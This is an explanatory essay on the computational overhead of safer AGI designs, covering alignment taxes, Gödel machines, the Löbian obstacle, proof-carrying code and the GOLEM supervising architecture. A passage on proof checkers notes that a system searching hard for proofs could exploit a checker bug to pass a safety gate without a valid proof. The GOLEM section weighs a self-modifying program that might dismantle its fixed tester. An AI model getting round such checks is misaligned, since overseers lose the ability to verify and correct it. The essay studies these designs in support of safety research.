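# Why Safer Designs for Artificial General Intelligence May Cost More Computation

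## What it means for a safer design to cost more computation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, instead of one narrow task. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind hopes to build AGI without severe harm. It focuses on systems that perform at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

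A system that capable could do great damage, because someone misuses it or because it pursues aims its developers never intended. Alignment is the work of preventing the second problem. Some proposed remedies restrict the system's design from the start. One design lets a system rewrite its own code only after it has proved the change is worth making. Others force a neural network to use few connections, so that people can trace how it reaches an answer. Still others split hard tasks into pieces small enough for a person to check.

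Restrictions like these tend to require more computation, the arithmetic that computer chips carry out. Developers use it mainly for training and inference. Training compute is used to build a model, as an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. This happens once per model. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, and more is needed for every question a user asks. Both take a lot of computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Research and training together took roughly half of the company's computation that year, and inference took the other half.

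The question is whether restrictions that make a system safer also require more computation to build or run it, and if so, how much more and why.

### Overhead

The comparison has to hold capability fixed, because a safe system is easy to build if it may be useless. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives the extreme case in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*: build a spreadsheet instead. Let *q* stand for a level of capability, such as a score on a demanding test. Let C_ordinary(*q*) be the computation that the ordinary design needs to reach *q*, and C_safe(*q*) the computation that the safer design needs to reach the same *q*. The overhead is the ratio:

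$$r(q) = \frac{C_{\text{safe}}(q)}{C_{\text{ordinary}}(q)}$$

An overhead of 1 means that the safer design needs the same amount of computation as the less safe one, and an overhead of 2 means that it needs twice as much. The ratio can fall below 1 if the safer design is more efficient. It is infinite if the safer design cannot reach *q* with any amount of computation.

Christiano (2017) made an early version of this comparison in his slides *Scalable AI control*. He took some "benchmark AI" and asked for an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient and stays so as the ingredients of the benchmark improve. The last condition matters because the overhead doubles if engineers make the ordinary design twice as efficient and the safer design gains nothing.

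Suppose an ordinary model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly and a safer version answers 74. The developer has the safer version write two answers to every question and keeps the better one, which raises the score to 80. Ignoring the computation needed to judge the answers, the safer version uses twice as much computation as the ordinary model, so its inference overhead is 2. Now suppose that only one question in ten needs four attempts and the rest need one. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 attempts per question, so the overhead is 1.3. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), a blog post by Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, discusses both patterns and puts the extra computation for the second at 40 percent. The correct figure is 30 percent, because the ordinary model would have made one of the four attempts anyway.

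The same averaging applies to much larger multiples. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) points out that using a hundred times as much computation on 0.1 percent of a system's actions adds only about 10 percent to the total. This helps only if developers can tell in advance which actions are dangerous.

### Three shapes of cost

An overhead measured at one level of capability is weak evidence of the overhead at the next. The table compares three imaginary safe designs. Each needs three times as much computation as the ordinary design when the ordinary design is small, but their overheads diverge as it grows.

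| Ordinary design costs | Safe design adds a fixed 20 units | Safe design costs a constant multiple | Safe design costs a growing multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 (r = 3) | 30 (r = 3) | 30 (r = 3) |
| 1,000 | 1,020 (r = 1.02) | 3,000 (r = 3) | about 9,500 (r ≈ 9.5) |
| 100,000 | 100,020 (r = 1.0002) | 300,000 (r = 3) | 3,000,000 (r = 30) |

A fixed addition becomes a smaller share of the total as systems grow. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, cost between 5 and 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, and he thought most of that effort would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. A constant multiple doesn't shrink this way. A system that always writes two answers uses twice as much computation at any size. The multiple grows when safety work increases faster than the size of the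 system. If a check had to compare every pair of components, a system with ten times as many components would need about a hundred times as much checking.

Christiano's standard for success is at the favourable end of the range. He counts an alignment strategy as successful if the share of resources that goes to alignment research and run-time overhead falls towards zero as systems become more powerful. The amount that goes to alignment may still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than everything else.

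Few people have measured how the computation needed for safety grows with capability. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models the safety effort for each kind of risk as a·N^α, where N is a stand-in for capability such as model size. If total effort is proportional to N, the share devoted to safety shrinks as N grows when α is below 1 and rises when α is above 1. Using public data on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, Canale estimated how much computation adversarial training (training on inputs designed to make a model fail) needs to push an attacker's success rate below 10 percent. This grew as N^0.60, so a model a hundred times larger would need about 16 times as much computation, with a 95 percent interval of 7 to 36 times. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models, the exponent for training away risky stated dispositions was 0.48. For sycophancy, the habit of telling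 users what they want to hear, the exponent was about 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the share shrinks.

These results cover particular risks and training methods on open models, and Canale makes no claim about the most capable systems. Canale also proves that when the total cost is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a fit on small models underestimates the growth at large sizes. For example, if the cost is 100·N^0.5 + N^1.2, the faster-growing second term is about 1 percent of the total at N = 1, and a curve fitted there would have an exponent near 0.5. At N = 1,000, the second term is more than half of the total.

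The overhead may also rise and then fall as AI systems become more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) contrasts problems that have a lasting solution, such as using fire-resistant materials against fires in buildings, with problems like computer security, where defenders have to keep up with each new technology. Cotton-Barratt expects most cases to mix the two, so that the share of spending needed for safety climbs to a peak and later settles at a lower level. For AI, he places the peak around mildly to moderately superhuman systems. This is a conjecture, but it explains why someone could expect a low overhead in the long run and still worry about the years before it.

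### When the cost falls due

Restricting how a network is built raises training compute, and may also raise inference compute if the restricted network has to be larger. Requiring a system to write out explanations or make several attempts raises inference compute at every use. Self-modification, in which a system changes its own code, weights or goals, can add further computation because a safe design may require each proposed change to pass a check before it takes effect.

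The amount of computation a gate uses depends on how many changes the system proposes, including the ones that fail. If each check takes 5 units of computation and only 20 of 1,000 proposals pass, the developer uses 5,000 units to get 20 improvements, or 250 per improvement.

The effect of an overhead on total spending depends on the share of the budget it applies to. If spending is split evenly between inference and research and training, as OpenAI's roughly was in 2025, doubling the cost of inference alone multiplies the total by 1.5. Doubling the cost of the final training run does less. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes that run as the last step of a long and expensive process of experiments. If the final run was also less than half of OpenAI's research and training budget, doubling its cost would have added less than 25 percent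 to the total. But researchers would probably have to run many of their experiments on the restricted design as well, which would make those experiments more expensive too.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost of making an AI system safe, in computation, development time or lost performance, compared with the unsafe alternative. The Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, developers have no reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its usefulness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example close to the maximum. AI systems at the level of 2010 cannot cause a catastrophe, but many developers would refuse to stop at that level because they would have to give up so much.

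Papers on language models often use the term more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a general test suite before safety training minus its score afterwards. This score difference measures lost capability without accounting for computation. The overhead describes the same gap as the added computation at a fixed level of capability. Leike prefers the overhead because it translates more directly into money.

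Researchers disagree about whether the tax is always positive. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the loss in its definition of the tax, under which safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, and cites an experiment in which better safety scores went with larger losses of capability. "Inevitably" looks too strong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, concludes from the evidence that safety and usefulness should be measured together, without assuming a loss. Canale cites work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. In that work, RLHF lowered the test scores of models below about 10 billion parameters and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. However, some of the gain from this kind of training has little to do with safety.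 Human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 largely because GPT-3 had not been trained to help them, and Leike notes that the comparison leaves out the usefulness lost when a model refuses legitimate requests.

Leike splits the alignment tax into three parts. A performance tax is a loss of capability relative to the unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation and payments to human raters. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned well enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but by late 2022 OpenAI could do similar work in three because it could reuse code and data.

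Two years earlier, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, drew a similar distinction for competition between AI systems. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and operate, and date-competitive if developers can have it about as soon. Which of the three matters most depends on the contest. If the first system past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage, a project that is twice as capable at half the price but 100 days late still loses. If AI systems take over the economy gradually across decades, 100 days hardly matter, and cost and performance decide the outcome. Overhead affects cost most directly, but for a developer with a fixed number of chips it means lower performance or a delay. Christiano's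 two responses to the tax are to reduce it and to find developers willing to accept it.

### Safer design patterns and the Pareto frontier

Shah and colleagues aim to make the tax smaller in the part of Google DeepMind's plan that covers what they call safer design patterns. These are design choices that cannot make a system safe by themselves but help the other defences. Shah and colleagues accept that such patterns can reduce performance, by which they mean whichever specific quality a choice trades against safety, such as cost, speed or reasoning ability. They use this narrow meaning because an unsafe agent does not perform well in any full sense. Their first example is an agent that explains its reasoning in a form people can read, and runs more slowly as a result.

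Shah and colleagues aim to "expand the Pareto frontier". A design is on the frontier if no known design is safer without performing worse, or performs better without being less safe. Suppose design A blocks 90 percent of harmful actions at an overhead of 1.5, design B blocks 90 percent at an overhead of 2, and design C blocks 95 percent at an overhead of 3. A and C are on the frontier, but B is not, because A gives the same protection with less overhead. If an engineer reduces C's overhead from 3 to 1.8, the frontier expands, and anyone who wants the stronger protection gives up less performance to get it. Shah and colleagues expect most progress on design patterns to come from researchers starting with a safe design and improving its performance. Occasionally a choice improves both safety and performance. Their example is the written reasoning of recent language models, which raises scores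 and makes the models easier to oversee.

Shah and colleagues also ask developers to measure the tradeoff before choosing a point on the frontier, using realistic tasks and conditions close to actual use. Their judgments about particular patterns are mostly expectations. They think that removing text about hostile AI from the training data might weaken a model's general abilities, including its ability to help with alignment research. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a later test of a related technique, which adds synthetic data to the training mix to improve a model's alignment. The effect on general capabilities appears to be marginal. Shah and colleagues expect quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the best few percent of their options instead of always taking the top one, to lose too much performance to justify the gain in safety. As of April 2025, they knew of no tests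 in frontier systems for most of the designs that limit how hard an agent optimizes.

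## The Gödel machine, which changes its code only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The paper contains definitions and theorems but no experiments.

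People write most learning algorithms by hand and then leave them fixed. Schmidhuber wanted a problem solver that could improve its own way of learning and make the best use of its limited time. Alignment researchers later took the proof requirement as a model of safe self-modification, because it rules out changes that make the system worse by the standard in its own axioms.

### From the first program to the first rewrite

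The machine's initial program has two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver that handles the outside world and may perform quite poorly. The other is a proof searcher that runs alongside it.

The searcher reasons from axioms, statements that it takes as given. They specify how each instruction changes the state of the hardware, what the starting program is, how the environment may respond, which inputs count as rewards and how much each computation costs. The axioms also define the utility, the quantity to maximise. Schmidhuber's standard choice is the expected total reward from the present moment to the end of the machine's life, T, where r(τ) is the reward at step τ:

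$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Proof search takes time away from the problem solver, so a long search lowers the utility.

The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, which build proofs out of a few fixed instructions. One instruction copies in an axiom. Another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. Another names a candidate rewrite. None of them can add a line that does not follow from the axioms, so an invalid proof cannot arise. A further instruction tests whether the latest line has the form that Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

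$$u(\text{rewrite at time } t_1) > u(\text{no rewrite at time } t_1)$$

If it does, and time t₁ has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the candidate program. That program may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. It may even replace the utility function, but only after a proof that the replacement does better by the old one's standard. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that the machine might swap its goal for a bogus one that promises easy rewards.

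He proves that any rewrite that passes is globally optimal in a particular sense. "No rewrite" means that the searcher keeps searching and may install some other rewrite later. A proof that rewriting now beats not rewriting therefore also shows that it beats waiting for any alternative the searcher would have found. If a much better rewrite were about to be found, the target theorem for the present one would be false, and consistent axioms would not yield a proof of it.

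The result holds relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher. If the utility function omits something that people care about, the machine can prove a harmful change useful and then make it. The theorem also does not establish how often a rewrite will meet the proof requirement. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, either because no proof exists or because finding one would take more time or memory than the machine has.

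### The price of finding a proof

Checking a proof takes little computation, because the checker only has to confirm that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a checker for the formal language Metamath that is only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

Finding a proof is much harder. A proof is a string of symbols, and there are 2^l different strings of l bits. A program that tries every 100-bit string has to go through about 1.3 × 10^30 of them, and 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text. At a billion billion strings per second, the search would take about 40,000 years. Each additional bit doubles the time.

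Schmidhuber's searcher improves on this by searching among proof techniques instead of proofs. A short program can write a very long proof, just as a short program can print a million zeros. The searcher gives each technique *w* a probability P(*w*) that shrinks as the technique gets longer. In phase *i* of the search, it runs every technique whose probability is at least 2^−i for 2^i × P(*w*) steps, so likely techniques get more time and every technique eventually gets enough. If some technique would write the required proof in *f* steps, the searcher finds it after roughly *f* / P(*w*) steps.

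Schmidhuber calls this searcher O()-optimal. O() notation describes how running time grows with the difficulty of a problem and drops constant factors. If a technique needs f(k) steps for a problem of difficulty k, the searcher needs O(f(k)). The notation omits the factor 1/P(*w*) because it does not depend on k, but the computer still has to do the extra work. For example, if a programming language has 32 equally likely instructions and a technique is 20 instructions long, P(*w*) is 32^−20, or 2^−100, and the searcher takes about 1.3 × 10^30 times as long as the technique would alone. Schmidhuber estimates that the constants in earlier methods of this kind, such as Leonid Levin's universal search, are typically far above 10^1000.

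Schmidhuber argues that the Gödel machine can escape such constants. The earlier methods have fixed searchers, whereas the Gödel machine's utility function counts actual time, so the machine could install a faster searcher after proving that the change is worthwhile. But it has to find the first such proof with the slow searcher it started with. Schmidhuber ends by asking which useful theorems designers should supply as extra axioms so that the machine does not have to prove them.

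The overhead depends on the comparison. If the machine spends half its time on proof search and never finds anything, it needs twice as much computation as its problem solver alone, an overhead of 2. Compared with a machine that improves itself by trial and error, its overhead is infinite at any level of capability that the starting problem solver can't reach. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove in advance that an AGI would keep to its initial goal, except for a fictitious design that uses "infeasibly much computational resources". For blind search, the arithmetic supports his opinion.

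### Proofs about a system's own successor

Another obstacle would remain even with unlimited computation. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a simplified system with a fallback policy, which could be as simple as "do nothing", and a suggester, a clever component that nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The system takes the action only if a verifier accepts the proof. Otherwise, it follows the fallback policy.

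Now let the proposed action be a self-modification, which replaces the system with a successor of the same design. To approve it, the present system has to prove that the successor will do at least as well as the fallback. It cannot list the successor's future actions. All it can establish from the code is that each one will either be the fallback or come with a proof. So it needs a general principle, for every statement φ:

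$$\text{if the successor's axioms prove } \varphi, \text{ then } \varphi \text{ is true}$$

A person who accepts the usual axioms of mathematics will probably also accept that whatever they prove is true, which is the reason to rely on the verifier in the first place. But a formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic cannot prove this about itself without contradiction. This follows from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If such a system can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. This does no harm for a single φ that the system proves anyway. But a system that could prove it for every statement would also prove 0 = 1. Every other statement follows from that contradiction, including every target theorem, so the verifier would approve any change to the code.

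If the successor uses the same standard axioms as the present system, the present system is too weak to approve it, even when the change is obviously safe. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle. If the designers add the missing principle to fix this, the system becomes inconsistent.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the second failure with an agent whose only goal is that a button gets pressed at some point. At each step it can press the button or leave its code unchanged and face the same choice again. An agent that relies on its successor's reasoning can argue that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the goal comes true either way, so waiting is acceptable. The same argument is available at every step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call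 this the procrastination paradox and note that it does not depend on formal logic. Christiano and others designed a system around probabilities to get past the Löbian obstacle, but it ran into almost the same problem. The weaker system avoids it because it cannot prove that waiting is acceptable, so it takes its fallback action and presses the button.

The simplest repair is a finite sequence of axiom systems in which each can prove the one below it sound. A system that starts at level seven can approve a successor at level six, and so on, but after seven rewrites it has reached the bottom. A more promising repair uses an endless sequence of sound axiom systems, each able to prove that the next is sound for statements of a restricted form. The statement "At every time, the AI has not yet destroyed the world" can have that form if the environment is computable. Fallenstein and Soares show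 how to state a goal that discounts future rewards in the same form, which permits unlimited rewrites. They still regard the problem as open.

They argue that the obstacle applies to Gödel machines. A Gödel machine can't show that a successor with the same axioms is consistent. It also can't rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent, in which case continuing as it is might by luck lead it to "prove" and carry out the best possible policy. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is still correct, because it assumes consistency and only describes rewrites that pass the proof requirement, but there may be few of these.

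Some useful changes should have short proofs. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where the machine earns the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its starting program first runs a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that the machine should stop the set-up and press the lever. This example seems to avoid the objection because no policy could earn more than the maximum, even one that the machine found by luck. Most improvements that matter for a general system have no such limit on reward.

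### What no checker can do

Requiring a proof before each change rules out some good changes, and a result from June 2026 suggests that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) shows that no safety checker for highly expressive systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound checker never certifies an unsafe system, a complete one certifies every safe system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size.

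The result depends heavily on the term "highly expressive", which means that the system can run any computation and that defining safety takes a logic strong enough to describe unrestricted recursion. For systems that may receive any input, the result rests on Rice's theorem of 1953, according to which no algorithm can decide a nontrivial property of what an arbitrary program computes. Considering only finite hardware helps only partly. A checker can always settle the question for one fixed finite system by going through all its states, but in the worst case this problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, a class called PSPACE. A checker that is always right therefore can't always be fast if P ≠ PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. No algorithm, however slow, can certify all possible finite systems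 at once.

Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to self-modification. If the rewriting process is unrestricted enough to turn a safe program into an unsafe one, no algorithm can tell, for every starting program, whether the next rewrite will preserve safety. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a related limit by a different argument. Any sound checker based on a fixed formal system misses some cases because they contain more information than the system can describe, and extra computation doesn't help.

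These are worst-case results about checkers that must handle every system. A developer has to certify only one, and can choose it for the ease of proving things about it. Gumbau Mezquita describes several such restrictions and what each gives up:

- Developers can limit the system to a small, fixed set of permitted rewrites. The theorem about self-modification may then not apply, but the system loses some of its ability to improve.
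- They can require a proof with every action. Checking stays fast, but the system cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.
- They can halt the system after each rewrite and check the new version before it runs. This costs time, and in the worst case a great deal of it.

The Gödel machine is of the second kind, sound if its axioms are but incomplete. The theorem shows that such a system must lose some acceptable actions, but not how many or how useful they are. In a well-chosen design, the lost actions might be rare, or they might include most of what makes the system useful.

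### Proposals for AI with proved guarantees

Two proposals accept such restrictions and argue that the burden is bearable. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, want all powerful AI to consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would run nothing else. AI systems could write the code and the proofs, but people would control the specification, and no AI would write the proof checker.

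Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a proof must exist because a computer has finitely many states. If a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. The argument is correct, but it puts no limit on the length of the proof. The PSPACE result concerns such finite systems, whose safety a checker can decide in principle but perhaps not in practice.

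They propose reducing the computation needed for proof search by splitting proofs into parts. Two separate subgoals of length n take about 2^n + 2^n tries instead of 2^(2n). With n = 50, that is about 2.3 × 10^15 tries instead of 1.3 × 10^30. This still requires finding the right subgoals, which they expected language models to become good at.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect no loss of performance at run time. They attribute the power of neural networks to how well the networks learn, and they regard a trained network as just one way to execute an algorithm. If researchers could extract that algorithm and rewrite it as ordinary verified code, the code might run as fast as the network or faster. But Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need to be AGI before it can turn its own black-box knowledge into code, so this ability might arrive too late. They place more hope in tools that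 let a second AI read the first one's network. They compare the expense of building all this with world output of about $105 trillion a year and ask how much human survival is worth.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence, which need not be a full proof, that the system meets the specification within the world model. The paper's scale of verifiers runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). Strong guarantees start at level 8, where users can see how much of the system's behaviour the method has not yet covered.

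Dalrymple and colleagues admit that such guarantees now impose "a very high burden" even for simple properties of software, because the work needs rare specialists. They expect AI systems to do much of this work. Such a system could be allowed to interact only with a theorem prover, which would limit the harm it could do.

Their main reply about the extra work of verification is that developers can spread it over many systems. Developers have to rerun a thorough set of tests for each new model, but they can reuse specifications and verification methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the methods take 100 units of work to develop and 2 to apply to each model, while testing takes 20 per model. Verification then takes less total work from the sixth model onwards. In this case the safety work is roughly a fixed addition, and its share shrinks as development continues.

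The argument applies better to development than to use. In the designs Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the verifier must approve any output before it can affect the world. When it does this while the system runs, new outputs need new evidence, so the extra computation recurs with every use. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest ways to reduce it, such as deploying the system for limited periods so that the verifier has a shorter span of behaviour to check.

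### Cheaper proofs, and what to prove

In 2023 and 2024 both proposals depended on a forecast that AI would automate formal proof. By late 2026 this had largely happened. In September Anthropic published a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs. The company had expected the job to take several years, according to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, but a team of Claude agents finished it in 11 days. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform that the agents used, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Lean's main library. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, notes that until then the theorem was the only one on a 20-year-old list of 100 such challenges without a computer-checked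 proof. Anthropic reports that the agents worked in parallel to write the intermediate statements, check one another's and prove them, while people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement.

The run on Fermat's theorem used about six billion output tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. TechRadar reports that the agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them. Blind enumeration would not have produced a single page. Proof search without guidance takes exponential computation, and learned guidance has removed much of that computation for this kind of mathematics.

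The agents did have earlier human work to guide them. According to the Xena post, the proof is a version of the argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, following an exposition from 1995. A self-modifying system would need proofs about its own new code, and nobody has written such proofs before. But AI systems also find proofs without a human version to follow. OpenAI's models, for example, have solved several of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

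A proof gate can also fail because of a bug in its proof checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bug that made Lean accept a short false proof. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. A system that searches hard for proofs is well placed to find such a bug, which would let it pass the gate without a valid proof. Small checkers like the 300-line one for Metamath lower this risk with almost no extra computation.

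The harder problem is specifying what the system should prove. Anthropic reports that for Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. Nobody can write the corresponding line for "this network is safe". Dalrymple and colleagues note that there are theoretical proposals for formal definitions of harm and causation, but neither is easy to define in general. An approximate definition may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. Learning the definition from people's behaviour does not solve this problem, because most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantities, fit many different preferences equally well.

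The theorem also needs axioms about the world. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that ordinary software is correct relative to a known machine, whereas AI systems act in environments that their designers only partly know. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that statistical guarantees, the usual substitute for proof, can miss rare events and are hard to combine across a larger system.

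Neural networks add a further difficulty because formal tools mostly prove their local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), these tools could handle only networks with a limited number of neurons or changes to a limited number of inputs. Better provers may raise those limits, but proving local robustness would still fall far short of proving safety.

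Narrower guarantees look much more achievable. Tegmark and Omohundro list examples such as a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that safety can be easier to specify for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can state formally that a car must not hit anything, but not what it means to recognise a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help with the specifications, for instance by finding cases where two candidate definitions give different results. People would still have to judge which definition is right.

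Proof search that takes little computation therefore helps a proof gate most when the claim is only about code. With a modern prover, a gate could plausibly approve a change that makes one of the problem solver's subroutines faster without changing its outputs. A proof that a change to a network's weights will make the system better at next year's tasks is much less plausible, because no axioms describe those tasks. Builders of self-improving agents have mostly replaced the proof with a test.

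## GOLEM, a fixed supervising program around a system that rewrites itself

A self-modifying system might not need a proof for every change if the part that judges the changes always stays the same. Ben Goertzel, the AGI researcher who doubted that anyone could prove in advance what an AGI will pursue, has long worked on the problem that his 2008 paper *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* calls goal drift. An AGI starts with one top-level goal and, as a side effect of revising its own code many times, ends up with a different one.

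Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, sketched a structure that might prevent this. The title comes from a friend's joke that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch from outside and keep reminding it of its goals. Goertzel realised that his design already had a component that did this. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014), a journal article, presented the architecture under a new name, short for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. It is a meta-architecture because developers could wrap it around many different AGI systems.

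### The parts, and which of them are fixed

The 2010 sketch has seven parts.

| Part | What it does | Can the system replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal evaluator | Scores each possible future by how well it fulfils the goal | No, it sits outside the system |
| Historical repository | Stores past actions, internal states and observations | Not specified |
| Operating program | Controls what the system does now | Yes |
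| Predictor | Estimates how likely a candidate operating program is to lead to a given future | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for programs that do well on whatever objective it receives | Yes |
| Tester | Checks candidate predictors against the historical repository | No, it is hard-wired |
| Metaprogram | Uses the searcher to find better searchers, predictors and operating programs, and divides computation among these searches | No, it is fixed |

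The futures that the goal evaluator scores include the system's own internal states, and the goal includes keeping this architecture in place. A candidate program that would probably dismantle the tester therefore gets a lower score, however well it does otherwise. If an operating program could falsify the repository's records, the tester would approve bad predictors even if the tester itself had not been changed.

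### One cycle of self-modification

The metaprogram begins by dividing the available computation according to a fixed rule. The searcher proposes new predictors, and the tester runs each one on past data to see how well it would have forecast what happened next. The searcher also proposes new searchers, which the metaprogram judges by the quality of the programs they find. Finally, the searcher proposes operating programs. The predictor estimates where each would lead, the goal evaluator scores those futures, and the metaprogram installs the program *P* with the highest expected score, summed over possible futures *W*:

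$$\text{score}(P) = \sum_{W} \Pr(W \mid P) \times \text{goal}(W)$$

As an invented example, suppose program A would score 70 on its tasks and program B would score 80, and the goal evaluator deducts 50 from any future in which the fixed parts are gone. If the predicted chance that B removes them is 60 percent, B's score is 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50, and the metaprogram installs A. If the predicted chance is 10 percent, B scores 75 and the metaprogram installs B. GOLEM's check on new programs is an estimate, so its reliability depends on the predictor.

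GOLEM's extra computation comes after the search for candidates, which a system that simply adopts a promising change also has to do. With 1,000 candidate programs and 200 futures for each, GOLEM makes 200,000 predictions and as many goal evaluations. Testing 50 candidate predictors on 10,000 past events takes another 500,000 predictions, and this number rises as the history grows unless the tester samples from it. Judging a new searcher takes a particularly large amount of computation because the metaprogram has to let it search and then evaluate what it found.

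Not all of this is overhead, because any self-improving system needs some way to tell which changes are promising, and better predictors and searchers make the system more capable as well as safer. The clearest loss comes from the parts that can never improve. Suppose they use 5 of every 100 units of computation at the start, and self-modification makes everything else 100 times more efficient. The same work then takes 5.95 units, 5 for the fixed parts and 0.95 for the rest. An unrestricted system that also sped up its equivalents of the fixed parts 100 times would need 1 unit, so GOLEM would use about six times as much computation.

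These are illustrations, because neither Goertzel's sketch nor the abstract of the 2014 paper estimates how much computation the design needs. The abstract offers an "informal but careful argument" that GOLEM may preserve its goals while radically improving its intelligence. It also describes a powerful special-purpose AI that estimates probabilities, which could well account for much of the computation.

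### Fewer freedoms, easier proofs

In 2010, Goertzel argued that the restriction makes assurance easier. He took his target from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who wanted a proof that the AI will try to maximise a given goal according to its beliefs and will keep this whole property as it modifies itself. The proof would not have to show that the physical world will turn out well. Goertzel thought such a proof might be hard for a system with total freedom to modify itself, but probably not for one with fairly limited restrictions. He proposed proving the result for a fixed outer structure first and relaxing the assumptions later.

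He thought one could very likely prove that GOLEM keeps its architecture while pursuing its goal, assuming that the goal evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He posted the idea after completing only part of a proof, so the theorem in his title is a conjecture.

If someone proved that GOLEM's architecture survives the system's rewrites, that single proof would cover every rewrite the fixed loop ever makes, whereas the Gödel machine has to find a new proof for each one. The proof would add a fixed amount of work, but it would establish less, because it would not show that any particular operating program is a good one.

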